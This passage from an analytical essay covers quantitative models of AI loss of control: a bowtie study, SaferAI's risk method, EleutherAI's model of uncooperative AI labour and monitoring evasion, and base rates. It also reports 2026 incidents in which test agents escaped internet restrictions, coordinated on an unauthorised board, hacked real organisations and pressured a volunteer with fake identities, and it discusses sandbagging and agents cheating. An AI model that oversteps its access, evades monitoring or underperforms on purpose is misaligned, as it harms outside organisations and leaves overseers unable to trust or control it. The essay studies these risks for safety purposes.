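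The most influential input is the vulnerability of the systems around the AI, because the result is proportional to it. Raising Pilditch's 20% to 50%, which is within the essay's margin of uncertainty, would raise the result from 1.6% to 3.9%, and certain vulnerability would raise it to 7.9%. The result would be 0.2% if people could always recognise the danger and 2.9% if they never could. Both inputs are assumptions with wide margins, for which the essay cites arguments in both directions. The network is useful for showing how much the result depends on these two assumptions, but it does not solve the problem of overlooked routes. In the table for the catastrophe itself, 30 of the 32 rows are zero because means, motive, opportunity and existence are all treated as strictly necessary.

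### The bowtie study of June 2026

A preprint posted in June 2026 without peer review uses a bowtie analysis to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Experts disagree by much more than three percentage points (the preprint cites a range of 10–80%), so the narrow interval needs an explanation.

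The left side of the bowtie has six threats. Each has a probability of arising and two or three preventive barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. For an AI that rapidly improves itself, the sandbox fails with a probability of 60%, limits on computing power with 40% and alignment techniques with 45%. All three fail with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 10.8%. The threat itself has a probability of 15%, so this route contributes 1.6%. The researchers add up the six routes:

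| Threat | Threat arises | All its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Pretending to share its developers' goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Values that people can no longer change | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabling the off switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misusing an aligned AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
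| Sum | | | 12.4% |

These are the most likely values. Each input to the simulation has a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. The probability density rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. The median is a little above 12.4% because the ranges for four of the threats extend further above the most likely value than below it.

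### Why the interval is so narrow

The simulation draws all 23 inputs on the left side independently in each of its 1,000 runs, so power-seeking may come out near the top of its range while deception comes out near the bottom, and the two errors largely cancel. Each of the six routes has a standard deviation of about 21% of its value, but the standard deviation of their sum is only about 9% of the total. The relative uncertainty of a sum of n similar, independent quantities is smaller than that of each quantity by a factor of √n, and 21% / √6 is about 9%. A million runs would give practically the same interval.

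The errors in these inputs are unlikely to be independent. Somebody who underestimates how hard advanced AI is to control will probably set the figures for power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown all too low. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, moving all six threats together from their lowest to their highest values raised the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the 90% interval.

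The barriers have the same problem. Alignment techniques protect against three of the threats, with the same range each time, but the simulation apparently draws a separate value for each threat. The same techniques can therefore be strong against one threat and weak against another in the same run. If all 23 inputs moved together, each always at the same percentile of its own range, the 90% interval would widen to about 6.4% to 23.5%. The inputs are probably partly correlated, but the published interval assumes they are completely independent.

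Correlated errors of this kind come from the analyst's incomplete knowledge of how reliable the barriers are. The barriers themselves can also fail together from a shared cause (common-cause failure), which raises both the probability of a loss of control and the uncertainty about it.

The ranges are also too narrow to represent what experts believe. The sandbox's failure probability runs only from 50% to 70%, and the researchers inferred it from discussions of a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. They note that no source directly gives the figures for several other inputs. Some of the evidence is circular. One source for the self-improvement threat is the philosopher Toby Ord's 1-in-10 estimate for unaligned AI, which covers the overall risk, not a threat before any barriers. The researchers are encouraged that their result agrees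 with expert estimates, but a model built partly from such estimates could be expected to agree with them.

Adding up the probabilities of the six routes is correct only if no two routes happen together, but a single AI system could seek power, deceive its developers and disable its off switch. With the most likely values, the sum is 12.4%, while an OR gate with independent routes would give 11.8%. If the smaller routes occurred only together with the largest one, the total would be 2.7%. The study's inputs therefore allow any total from 2.7% to 12.4%, depending on how much the routes overlap. The last row of the table concerns people who misuse an AI that obeys them, which is not a rogue AI in the narrower sense. Without that row, the sum drops to 10.0%.

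### A severity score that is not conditional

The right side of the bowtie has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with severities between 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale. The study reports an expected severity of 1.85. The abstract presents this as the severity given that people have lost control, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios.

The formula in the preprint implies otherwise. For each consequence, it multiplies the probability of losing control by the probability that all the barriers fail and by the severity, then adds up the results. Without the first factor, the AI's values becoming permanent contributes 0.6 × 0.65 × 9 = 3.5, and all six consequences total about 14.1. Multiplying this by the 12.8% probability of losing control gives 1.8, very close to the published score of 1.85. The published score therefore already includes the 87%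 chance that people never lose control.

The conditional figure would be about 14 on a scale that ends at 10. It can exceed the maximum because the formula adds up consequences that can occur together, so it is not an average severity. The probability that at least one of these consequences follows a loss of control is more meaningful. If their barriers fail independently, that probability is 85%, and since even the mildest consequence has a severity of 7, the mitigation in this model mostly fails.

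The interval around the score also looks too narrow. It runs from 1.75 to 1.96, about 6% either side of the median, while the interval for the probability of losing control extends about 12% either side. A product can't be less uncertain, in relative terms, than one of its independent factors. The simulation may have kept that probability fixed when it calculated the severity.

### SaferAI's method, step by step

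In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a more elaborate approach for estimating how much AI adds to an existing danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

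1. *Choose scenarios.* The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep the combinations that are realistic, common and likely to change with AI. One of the nine is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money.
2. *Break each scenario into factors.* The expected damage per year is the number of attackers × the attempts each makes × the probability of success × the damage per success. The probability of success is a chain of necessary steps, taken from a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics. Some steps contain OR gates for alternative techniques.
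3. *Estimate the baseline.* This is the risk without useful AI, based on past attacks and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to one of them. He objected to all three.
4. *Choose indicators.* These are measurements of an AI system that say something about a factor. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real security flaws).
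5. *Link the indicators to the factors.* Nine experts estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if a given task was the hardest its AI could solve. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make about 50 such estimates.
6. *Combine everything.* A Bayesian network joins the benchmark scores to the factors, and a Monte Carlo simulation calculates the distribution of the damage.

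Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $100,000 in damage. This gives a baseline of $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 75 per gang and the success rate to 4%, the damage triples to $30 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how the method accounts for the number of gangs and the damage per attack, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

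The last step handles correlated errors better than the bowtie study does. In every run, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes all the inputs from that person. Suppose a pessimist gives two necessary steps 80% each and an optimist gives them 20% each. Taking one expert at a time produces 64% or 4%, an average of 34%. Choosing an expert separately for each step would produce 64%, 16%, 16% or 4%, with an average of 25% and fewer extreme results. The method therefore preserves the difference between generally pessimistic and generally optimistic views. However, the simulation still draws each factor separately within one expert's answers, so if an expert's errors all lean in the same direction, his results will look more certain than they should.

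The benchmark scores are another shared cause, because a more capable AI makes several steps easier at once. But Murray and colleagues leave out some connections for simplicity, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it succeeds more often.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. One good reason for caution is their experiment in which a language model played five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The model's and the human experts' predicted increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

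### What a rogue-AI version would lack

Murray and colleagues believe their method can be extended to loss of control, although they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the third step would have to change, because loss of control has no pre-AI baseline. Criminals attacked companies long before they had AI, so historical data constrain the cyberattack model even if the estimated effect of AI is wrong. There is no risk of rogue AI without AI, so the whole estimate would depend on the part of the method with the least data.

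A risk model for rogue AI would also need a different kind of indicator. A ransomware gang's motives are known, so a benchmark only has to measure whether AI makes the gang more capable. Much of the dispute about rogue AI is over whether the system would try to escape correction at all, which a hacking benchmark doesn't measure. The same gap appears in another adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025). As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that it is misused if it exists, times the probability that harm occurs if it is misused. For rogue AI, the middle factor would have to be the probability that the system itself uses the capability against people's will. The framework uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact values, which suits such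 a poorly known quantity, but evidence would still be needed to choose a band.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers a possible indicator, a loss-of-control score for AI models, and compares it with how often the models fail in contained simulations. Some simulations test whether a model pursues hidden aims, and others test whether several models work together to get around restrictions. Across 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate is 0.84. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, but even a correlation of 0.54 would make the score informative about behaviour in simulations. Experts would still have to estimate how a failure rate in simulations translates into one in the real world.

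An AI system may also deliberately perform below its ability in evaluations, which would make all the indicators that depend on its test results too low. Murray and colleagues expect that an explicit probability for such underestimates would outweigh every other parameter in a large model. The bowtie study has the same kind of correlated error, but the problem is probably worse for rogue AI than for cybercrime, because the systems with the strongest reason to hide their abilities are the ones the model is meant to detect.

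Rogue AI also has no equivalent of the hacking catalogue, because nobody has observed enough rogue systems to list their tactics. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) instead looks for weak points in the loop of commands and feedback between people and an AI system. In one of its cases, the system does what its operators want because it has decided to, not because they commanded it. A fault tree could easily miss this, since no component has failed yet and everything looks normal until the operators give a command the system would not have chosen for itself.

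Finally, security companies could check the cyber model's prediction that one kind of ransomware attack will increase substantially once AI systems master BountyBench. The main prediction of a model of permanent loss of control can't be checked until it is too late, although the model's earlier steps could be compared with incidents. The cyber model also looks only about a year ahead, so it can treat the world as fixed. Over several decades, developers would improve their defences in response to failures, and AI systems might learn to get around the new defences. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so an analyst who wants to include this feedback has to model it period by period.

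## Simulating the contest for control over time

A dynamical model can handle such feedback. The analyst writes down a starting situation and rules for how it changes, and a computer applies the rules repeatedly, each time to the previous result. The probability that monitoring misses something, which is a fixed input in a fault tree, can then rise or fall depending on what AI systems have done so far.

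Some of this feedback already exists. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data for new models, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess whether trained models are safe. If the models did some of that work in ways the developers didn't want, the next generation could be harder to correct and might do the same more often.

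In summer 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a model of this process on its blog. The model's main author, David Johnston, presents it as a proof of concept for an early warning system. The central quantity is the share of AI development work that is uncooperative. A higher share would make losing control more likely, but the share is not itself the probability of losing control.

### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

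Johnston counts work as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce successors that misbehave too. He counts by task, so an agent that sabotages one task in twenty does 5% uncooperative work. Five processes change the share:

- *Leakage.* People and cooperative AI systems produce some uncooperative AI by accident, for example by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training.
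- *Self-propagation.* Uncooperative AI produces more uncooperative AI, either on purpose or because new systems inherit so much from old ones.
- *Monitoring.* People and cooperative AI systems find and document kinds of misbehaviour.
- *Evasion.* This covers everything that hides misbehaviour from monitoring. Uncooperative AI creates part of it, and the rest builds up because larger and more complex systems are harder to check.
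- *Fixing.* Developers filter out misbehaviour they have documented, or retrain their systems against it.

EleutherAI's illustrated introduction, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, depicts evasion as a fog and monitoring as a lamp. Cooperative labour brightens the lamp, which leads to more fixes and more cooperative labour. Uncooperative labour thickens the fog and so protects itself. The equations show which loop is stronger.

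### The equations

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u the cooperative share, and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Before any fixes, the production of new uncooperative labour is

G = k(c + h) + ru.

Here k is the leakage rate and r is how effectively uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The full model has separate leakage rates for people and AI, but the central estimate sets them equal. Fixes intercept a fraction f of G. They destroy 70% of what they intercept and turn the rest into cooperative labour, so the new uncooperative labour U and the total new labour T are

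U = (1 − f)G

T = c + h + ru − 0.7fG.

The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new production:

u′ = 1.75(U/T − u).

The symbol u′ means the rate at which u changes. The factor 1.75 represents how quickly new systems replace old ones. It affects how fast the share moves but not where it settles.

At the start, u is 5%, h is 5, k is 0.062, r is 1 and f is 28%. This gives G = 0.42, U = 0.30 and T = 5.92, so uncooperative labour gets 5.1% of new production and its share hardly changes. If human labour became negligible and everything else stayed the same, uncooperative labour would get 8.0% and its share would start to rise. At present leakage makes up 88% of G because people still do most of the work, but self-propagation becomes more important as AI does more of it.

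The fixed fraction f also changes. It depends on three stocks, measured relative to the amount of AI labour: documented but unfixed misbehaviour b, fixed misbehaviour s, and evasion x.

b′ = m(c + h)/T − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

x′ = p + amu/T − x

Here m is the productivity of monitoring, ρ is the fix rate, p is the evasion that comes with growth itself, and a is the advantage of evasion over monitoring. The last term in each line accounts for dilution, because a given amount of monitoring covers less as AI labour grows. These lines assume, as the central estimate does, that people and AI are equally good at monitoring. The observed fraction of misbehaviour is (b + s)/(b + s + x), and the fixed fraction is f = s/(b + s + x).

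### Growth as the clock

These equations measure time by the growth of AI labour rather than in months. One unit is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72, the base of natural logarithms, so a doubling takes 0.69 units.

This choice removes the need to forecast how fast AI will advance. Let A be the total AI labour and Λ the speed at which it reproduces. Uncooperative labour grows by ΛAU per month and total AI labour by ΛAT. The uncooperative share therefore changes by Λ(U − uT) per month, while the clock advances by ΛT. Dividing one by the other gives

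U/T − u,

and Λ has disappeared. This is the equation for u′ without the replacement factor. A fast and a slow expansion of AI labour lead through the same sequence of shares, only on different dates.

The cancellation works only if everything else keeps pace with AI growth, and fixing may not. Johnston calculates the fix rate, ρ, by dividing the doubling time of AI labour by the halving time of known misbehaviour. If AI labour grew half as fast and fixes took as many months as before, ρ would double. So a slowdown can help in this model, but only to the extent that monitoring or fixing does not slow down too.

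### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | OpenAI's monitoring of its models; simulated tests of Google's Gemini models |
| Observed fraction | 50% | Monitoring experiments (about 30–90%); detection of cyberattacks by their victims (about 43%) |
| Leakage, k | 0.062 | Calculated on the assumption that today's uncooperative share is stable |
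| Self-propagation, r | 1 | Assumption that neither pool has an advantage |
| Evasion advantage, a | 2 | Judgement; Johnston has no strong reason to rule out 10 |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour in Anthropic's models halves in about four months; AI labour doubles in about five |
| Human labour, h | 5 | Estimate that AI speeds up its developers by about 20% |

The first two inputs determine the true uncooperative share today. If monitoring observes half of all misbehaviour and the observed rate is 2.5%, the true rate is 0.025 / 0.5 = 5%. The true rate would be 8.3% if monitoring observed 30% of misbehaviour, and 2.8% if it observed 90%.

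The 2.5% is uncertain. One of its sources is *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), an audit that put Gemini models into 17 simulated situations that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in 2–3% of runs, but the rate fell almost to zero when the researchers made the situations more realistic and removed prompts that encouraged misbehaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an article on the same project, gives a rate of up to 8% with a more adversarial auditor. In one scenario, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights lowered the rate from 6.2% to 0.2%.

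These differences are large enough to reverse the model's result. If we refit the model's inputs using an observed rate of 0.2%, the uncooperative share settles at about 1%. With a rate of 8%, it rises to 100%. Neither 0.2% nor 8% is a better estimate than 2.5%, since one comes from a single scenario and the other from an auditor that was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Johnston points out that real AI research may involve harder problems than these tests, and models cheat more on hard problems.

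There is even less data on self-propagation. Evaluators agree that current AI systems can't yet copy themselves and survive without human help, but a habit can also pass from one model to the next through training data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a language model to prefer owls. They had each copy generate sequences of numbers, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of answers naming an owl fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, the preference kept about 90% of its strength per generation, although the number sequences never mentioned owls.

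If we very loosely treat 0.9 as a value of r, the long-run uncooperative share would fall from 25% to about 16%. But a harmless preference that nobody is trying to spread is a poor stand-in for deliberate self-propagation. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three starting models partly because those models produced plenty of usable data.

Bad behaviour can also spread without training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary AI agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 14% of the 100 agents in a Google DeepMind experiment cheated, some after first refusing, and 24% objected. Neither result gives a value for r, which also depends on how much of the behaviour survives into the next generation.

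### Why the share settles near 25%

With the central inputs, the uncooperative share of labour rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. At that level, monitoring observes only about a third of the misbehaviour, and fixes intercept 19% of new uncooperative labour. The rest makes up 25% of new production, which is just enough to keep the share constant.

If AI labour doubles every five months, it will equal human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share rises slowly, passing 10% roughly 1.4 years after that point and 20% more than five years after it. Many other combinations of inputs give worse results. Among those where the share ends above 20%, half pass 20% within about 1.4 years of AI labour equalling human labour, and a quarter within five months.

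EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk. The threshold is fairly arbitrary, but the equations become less reliable above it. For example, they don't include the possibility that a large uncooperative pool could attack the cooperative one directly, or that people might respond to obvious trouble by moving resources into safety. The 25% is therefore better read as "well above 10%" than as a forecast of a stable truce.

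The result is also very sensitive to self-propagation. If uncooperative labour reproduces itself just 3 or 4% more effectively, its share rises to 100%, which Johnston calls full takeover. This happens because the forces that raise and lower the share are almost balanced over a wide range. At a share of 50%, uncooperative labour gets 49.2% of new production if r is 1, so its share slowly falls back towards 25%. If r is 1.04, it gets 50.1% and its share keeps rising. No existing experiment can measure r to within 4%.

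### What would keep it below 10%

Johnston changed one input at a time to see what would keep the uncooperative share below 10% in the long run:

| Input | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation | Below 0.7 instead of 1 |
| Monitoring | Three times as much |
| Fix rate | About six times as high |

He treats leakage and self-propagation mainly as facts about the world that might turn out better than expected. Developers can invest in the other two directly. Being more careful only while people still do most of the work has no lasting effect, because human labour becomes negligible and the share ends up at the same value.

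Monitoring helps more than fixing because developers can only fix what they have found. At the central fix rate, they have fixed 56% of documented misbehaviour. Increasing that rate sixfold raises this to 88%. Even instant fixes would leave an uncooperative share of about 8%, because about half of all misbehaviour would remain unseen.

An EleutherAI post concludes that investment in safety should roughly triple, which assumes that three times the money buys three times the monitoring. But its discussion of the AI 2027 scenario suggests that results grow with the square root of investment, in which case tripling the monitoring would require nine times the money.

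### The warning signal as evidence

Johnston also ran a Monte Carlo simulation that varied seven of the inputs over wide ranges. In 35% of simulated worlds, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. He then tested a simple warning signal, which is whether observed misbehaviour is above today's 2.5% when AI labour equals human labour.

If it is at or below today's level, 60% of worlds end well. The odds go from 35:65 to 60:40, so the likelihood ratio is

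(60/40) / (35/65) = 2.8.

Of the simulated runs in which observed misbehaviour is above today's level, 29% end well. The likelihood ratio is (29/71) / (35/65) = 0.76, which is weak evidence of a bad outcome.

The three percentages together imply that only about a fifth of worlds have the low reading. Out of 1,000 worlds:

| Reading | Ends well | Ends badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below today's level | 116 | 78 | 194 |
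| Above today's level | 234 | 572 | 806 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the worlds that end well therefore also set off the alarm. A government that stopped AI development at the first reading above 2.5% would usually be stopping a bad path, but it would also stop most of the good ones.

The signal is more informative later. When AI labour is five times human labour, 79% of worlds with a low reading end well, compared with 22% of those with a high one. The likelihood ratios for a good ending are about 7 for a low reading and 0.5 for a high one. They replace the earlier ratios and can't be multiplied by them, because both readings come from the same path and are closely related. Waiting for the later reading takes about another year at the central growth rate, and by then the fastest failures are well under way.

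The 35% depends on the ranges Johnston chose, including an 18% chance that leakage is between 0.22 and 0.95, and is not a measured frequency of good outcomes. Somebody who thinks control is easier might start at 80%. Using the same likelihood ratios, she would move to 92% after a low reading and 75% after a high one, if she agrees with Johnston about what good and bad worlds look like.

### Why a clean record never certifies safety

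The observed rate of misbehaviour is the true rate multiplied by the fraction that is observed. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean a true rate of 5% with half of it observed, or 10% with a quarter observed. If the true rate doubles while monitoring becomes half as effective, the observed rate stays the same.

For every good path in the simulation, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour never differs from the good path's by more than two percentage points. Measuring observed misbehaviour for more years can't reliably tell the two apart. It is easier to show that a path is bad, because if monitors correctly observe misbehaviour in 20% of the work, the true share can't be below 10%.

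The observed rate of misbehaviour is still informative because evasion takes time to build up. Uncooperative AI has to operate before it can add much to the existing stock of evasion, so monitoring usually detects part of an increase before losing effectiveness. On the central path, the true share of uncooperative AI rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while observed misbehaviour rises a little over threefold, to about 8%.

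The owl experiment is a small example of the two rates of misbehaviour diverging, though it studied a harmless preference rather than misbehaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the instructions that normally precede a conversation with the model, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. A test of behaviour alone would therefore have found nothing, but measurements of the model's internal activity still showed a trace of the preference.

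Johnston proposes estimating the observed fraction by retesting old models with new audits. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier ones missed a lot, but once new audits stop finding more, they have probably found most of it. Older Anthropic models' misbehaviour scores tended to rise when the company retested them, as his equations predict. This is only weak support for his whole model, because better audits would find more under almost any theory, and a new audit may raise more false alarms.

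### A comparison with AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a sudden failure. The AI system Agent-3 is not hostile to its developers, but its successor, Agent-4, is hostile and plans to make the next system loyal to Agent-4. The change takes four to six months, during which effective AI labour grows about sevenfold.

Johnston represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, meaning that 90% of cooperative labour's effort to reproduce itself ends up producing uncooperative AI. The jump causes a visible hump in observed misbehaviour because the new uncooperative labour has not yet had time to develop much evasion. In the scenario, tests of Agent-4 give a similar warning. A smooth path can reach the same end without a hump, but Johnston's example requires the uncooperative share to be near 40% already and monitoring to observe only about 7%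 of it, which he considers implausible.

With leakage at 0.9, holding the uncooperative share near 10% takes a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and the fix rate. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, developers slow AI progress to about a tenth of its speed and put much more effort into safety. If that effort also grows tenfold and results grow with its square root, the total improvement is 10 × √10, or about 32. Johnston finds the agreement with the thirtyfold figure surprising, but it is not strong evidence for either account because he had to guess both the leakage and the increase in effort from the story's text.

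The main difference is that leakage rises and falls sharply in *AI 2027* but stays constant in Johnston's model. Johnston thinks it changes too much in the scenario and too little in his model.

### Objections to the model

Leakage could rise if more capable systems pursue broader goals that conflict more often with people's instructions. It could also accumulate through training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a safe model on its own safe outputs, together with a harmless additional cue. Over several rounds, the model became increasingly willing to answer harmful requests. A constant leakage rate estimated from today's mostly human-led development could miss this effect.

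Self-propagation is unlikely to stay constant either. If some kinds of uncooperative behaviour spread better than others, they will make up a growing part of the pool, and the average r will rise. Self-propagation may also fluctuate, for instance when a new way of spreading works until people block it. In Johnston's exploratory simulations, moderate fluctuations in leakage and self-propagation lowered the share of worlds that end well from 35% to between 25% and 29%.

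*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains how the advantage could shift from one side to the other. In its model, AI systems of the same family can all fail at once, and people decide which to restore. If people favour systems that have helped them, natural selection can favour helpfulness even though helping uses up resources. Selection stops favouring helpfulness if people can't tell which systems helped, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. In Johnston's terms, r could be below 1 while AI depends on people and rise as that dependence ends.

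Their model also gives reason to doubt that stricter control helps. When people judge AI systems imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. But in Johnston's equations a higher fix rate always helps, because evasion depends on the amount of uncooperative labour and not on how hard people try to suppress it.

Johnston also assumes that all misbehaviour is self-propagating, which he acknowledges is not true today but expects to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. Johnston's assumption makes the central result more pessimistic, while assuming constant rates probably makes it more optimistic, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

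The model also assumes that monitoring misses some misbehaviour but never flags good work by mistake. Suppose instead that monitors observe half of all misbehaviour and wrongly flag 1% of cooperative work. An observed rate of 2.5% would then imply a true share of about 3%, rather than the 5% implied without false alarms. With false alarms, stricter monitoring would also cause developers to discard or redo more good work. In a test by Treutlein and colleagues, auditors identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones, but two models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

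Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions. He considers leakage and self-propagation its least satisfactory parts, and the result depends heavily on both.

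## What few events and near misses can show

Many of the inputs so far have been guesses, and an analyst would rather use counts of real events. Nobody has recorded a permanent loss of control, so she has to count something else, such as comparable past events, near misses, or tests in which nothing went wrong.

### Three reference classes

The usual starting point is a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class in which the event happened. At least three reference classes for rogue AI are defensible (the first two totals are round numbers):

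- *New technologies.* People have introduced perhaps 100 major technologies since 1800, and none has killed a tenth of humanity.
- *AI models.* Developers have released perhaps 1,000 large AI models, and nobody has permanently lost control of one.
- *Species that met a more capable one.* When modern humans spread from Africa into Europe and Asia, at least four other kinds of human lived there, including Neanderthals and Denisovans. All of them died out, though researchers dispute how far modern humans were to blame.

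No failures in 100 cases doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each case fails independently with probability p, the probability of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rate is therefore at most about 3% per technology and 0.3% per AI model. For the extinct humans, the calculation gives a lower bound instead. Four extinctions out of four have a 5% probability if p⁴ = 0.05, so the rate is at least 47%.

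These rates can't simply be averaged, because they refer to different events and units. Even the low rate per AI model could add up to a large risk. If each model carried a 0.3% risk, the next 1,000 models would have a 95% chance of including at least one permanent loss of control. More generally, a record of n cases without a failure can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next n.

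People who think of advanced AI as a tool will estimate the base rate from past technologies, while those who think of it as a rival will use extinct human species. Much of their disagreement is already about whether AI is more like a tool or a rival, so their base rates mostly reflect their priors.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few catastrophes to count. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme that studies precursors, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe, in this case damage to a reactor's core. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given the safety systems that were still working. The event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

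In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. There was no accident, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts estimated that the plant's condition over the previous year had created about a 0.6% chance of core damage.

The rate of catastrophe is then a sum over all kinds of precursor:

rate of catastrophe = sum of (rate of each precursor × probability that it goes on to catastrophe).

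Suppose a country's reactors have ten minor precursors a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one serious precursor every ten years, with a 1 in 200 chance. The expected rate of core damage is 10 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0006 a year, or about one accident in 1,700 years. Five sixths of that rate comes from the serious precursors, although they make up about 1% of the events.

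This works for reactors because analysts can estimate both factors. They have a long record of precursors, and they know the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators fairly well because operators test this equipment so often. An event tree combines those rates into the probability that a particular precursor becomes an accident.

### The precursors of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed possible precursors to a loss of control. These incidents all occurred in tests in which people had asked AI agents to hack something.

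The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

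*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents should not have been able to communicate with each other at all. The three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

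OpenAI noticed the break-in on 19 July, six days after it had ended, when a security alert led staff to the agents. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

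OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 test runs. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had left out, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

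The third disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

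### What to divide by

The first factor in the precursor formula is a rate, so it requires a count of opportunities as well as a count of failures. The published figures give very different rates:

| Source | Failures | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 runs of one challenge | 1 in 12 |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands of agents | Between about 1 in 14 and 1 in 140 |
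| Anthropic, July | 6 runs | 141,006 test runs with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, later | 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

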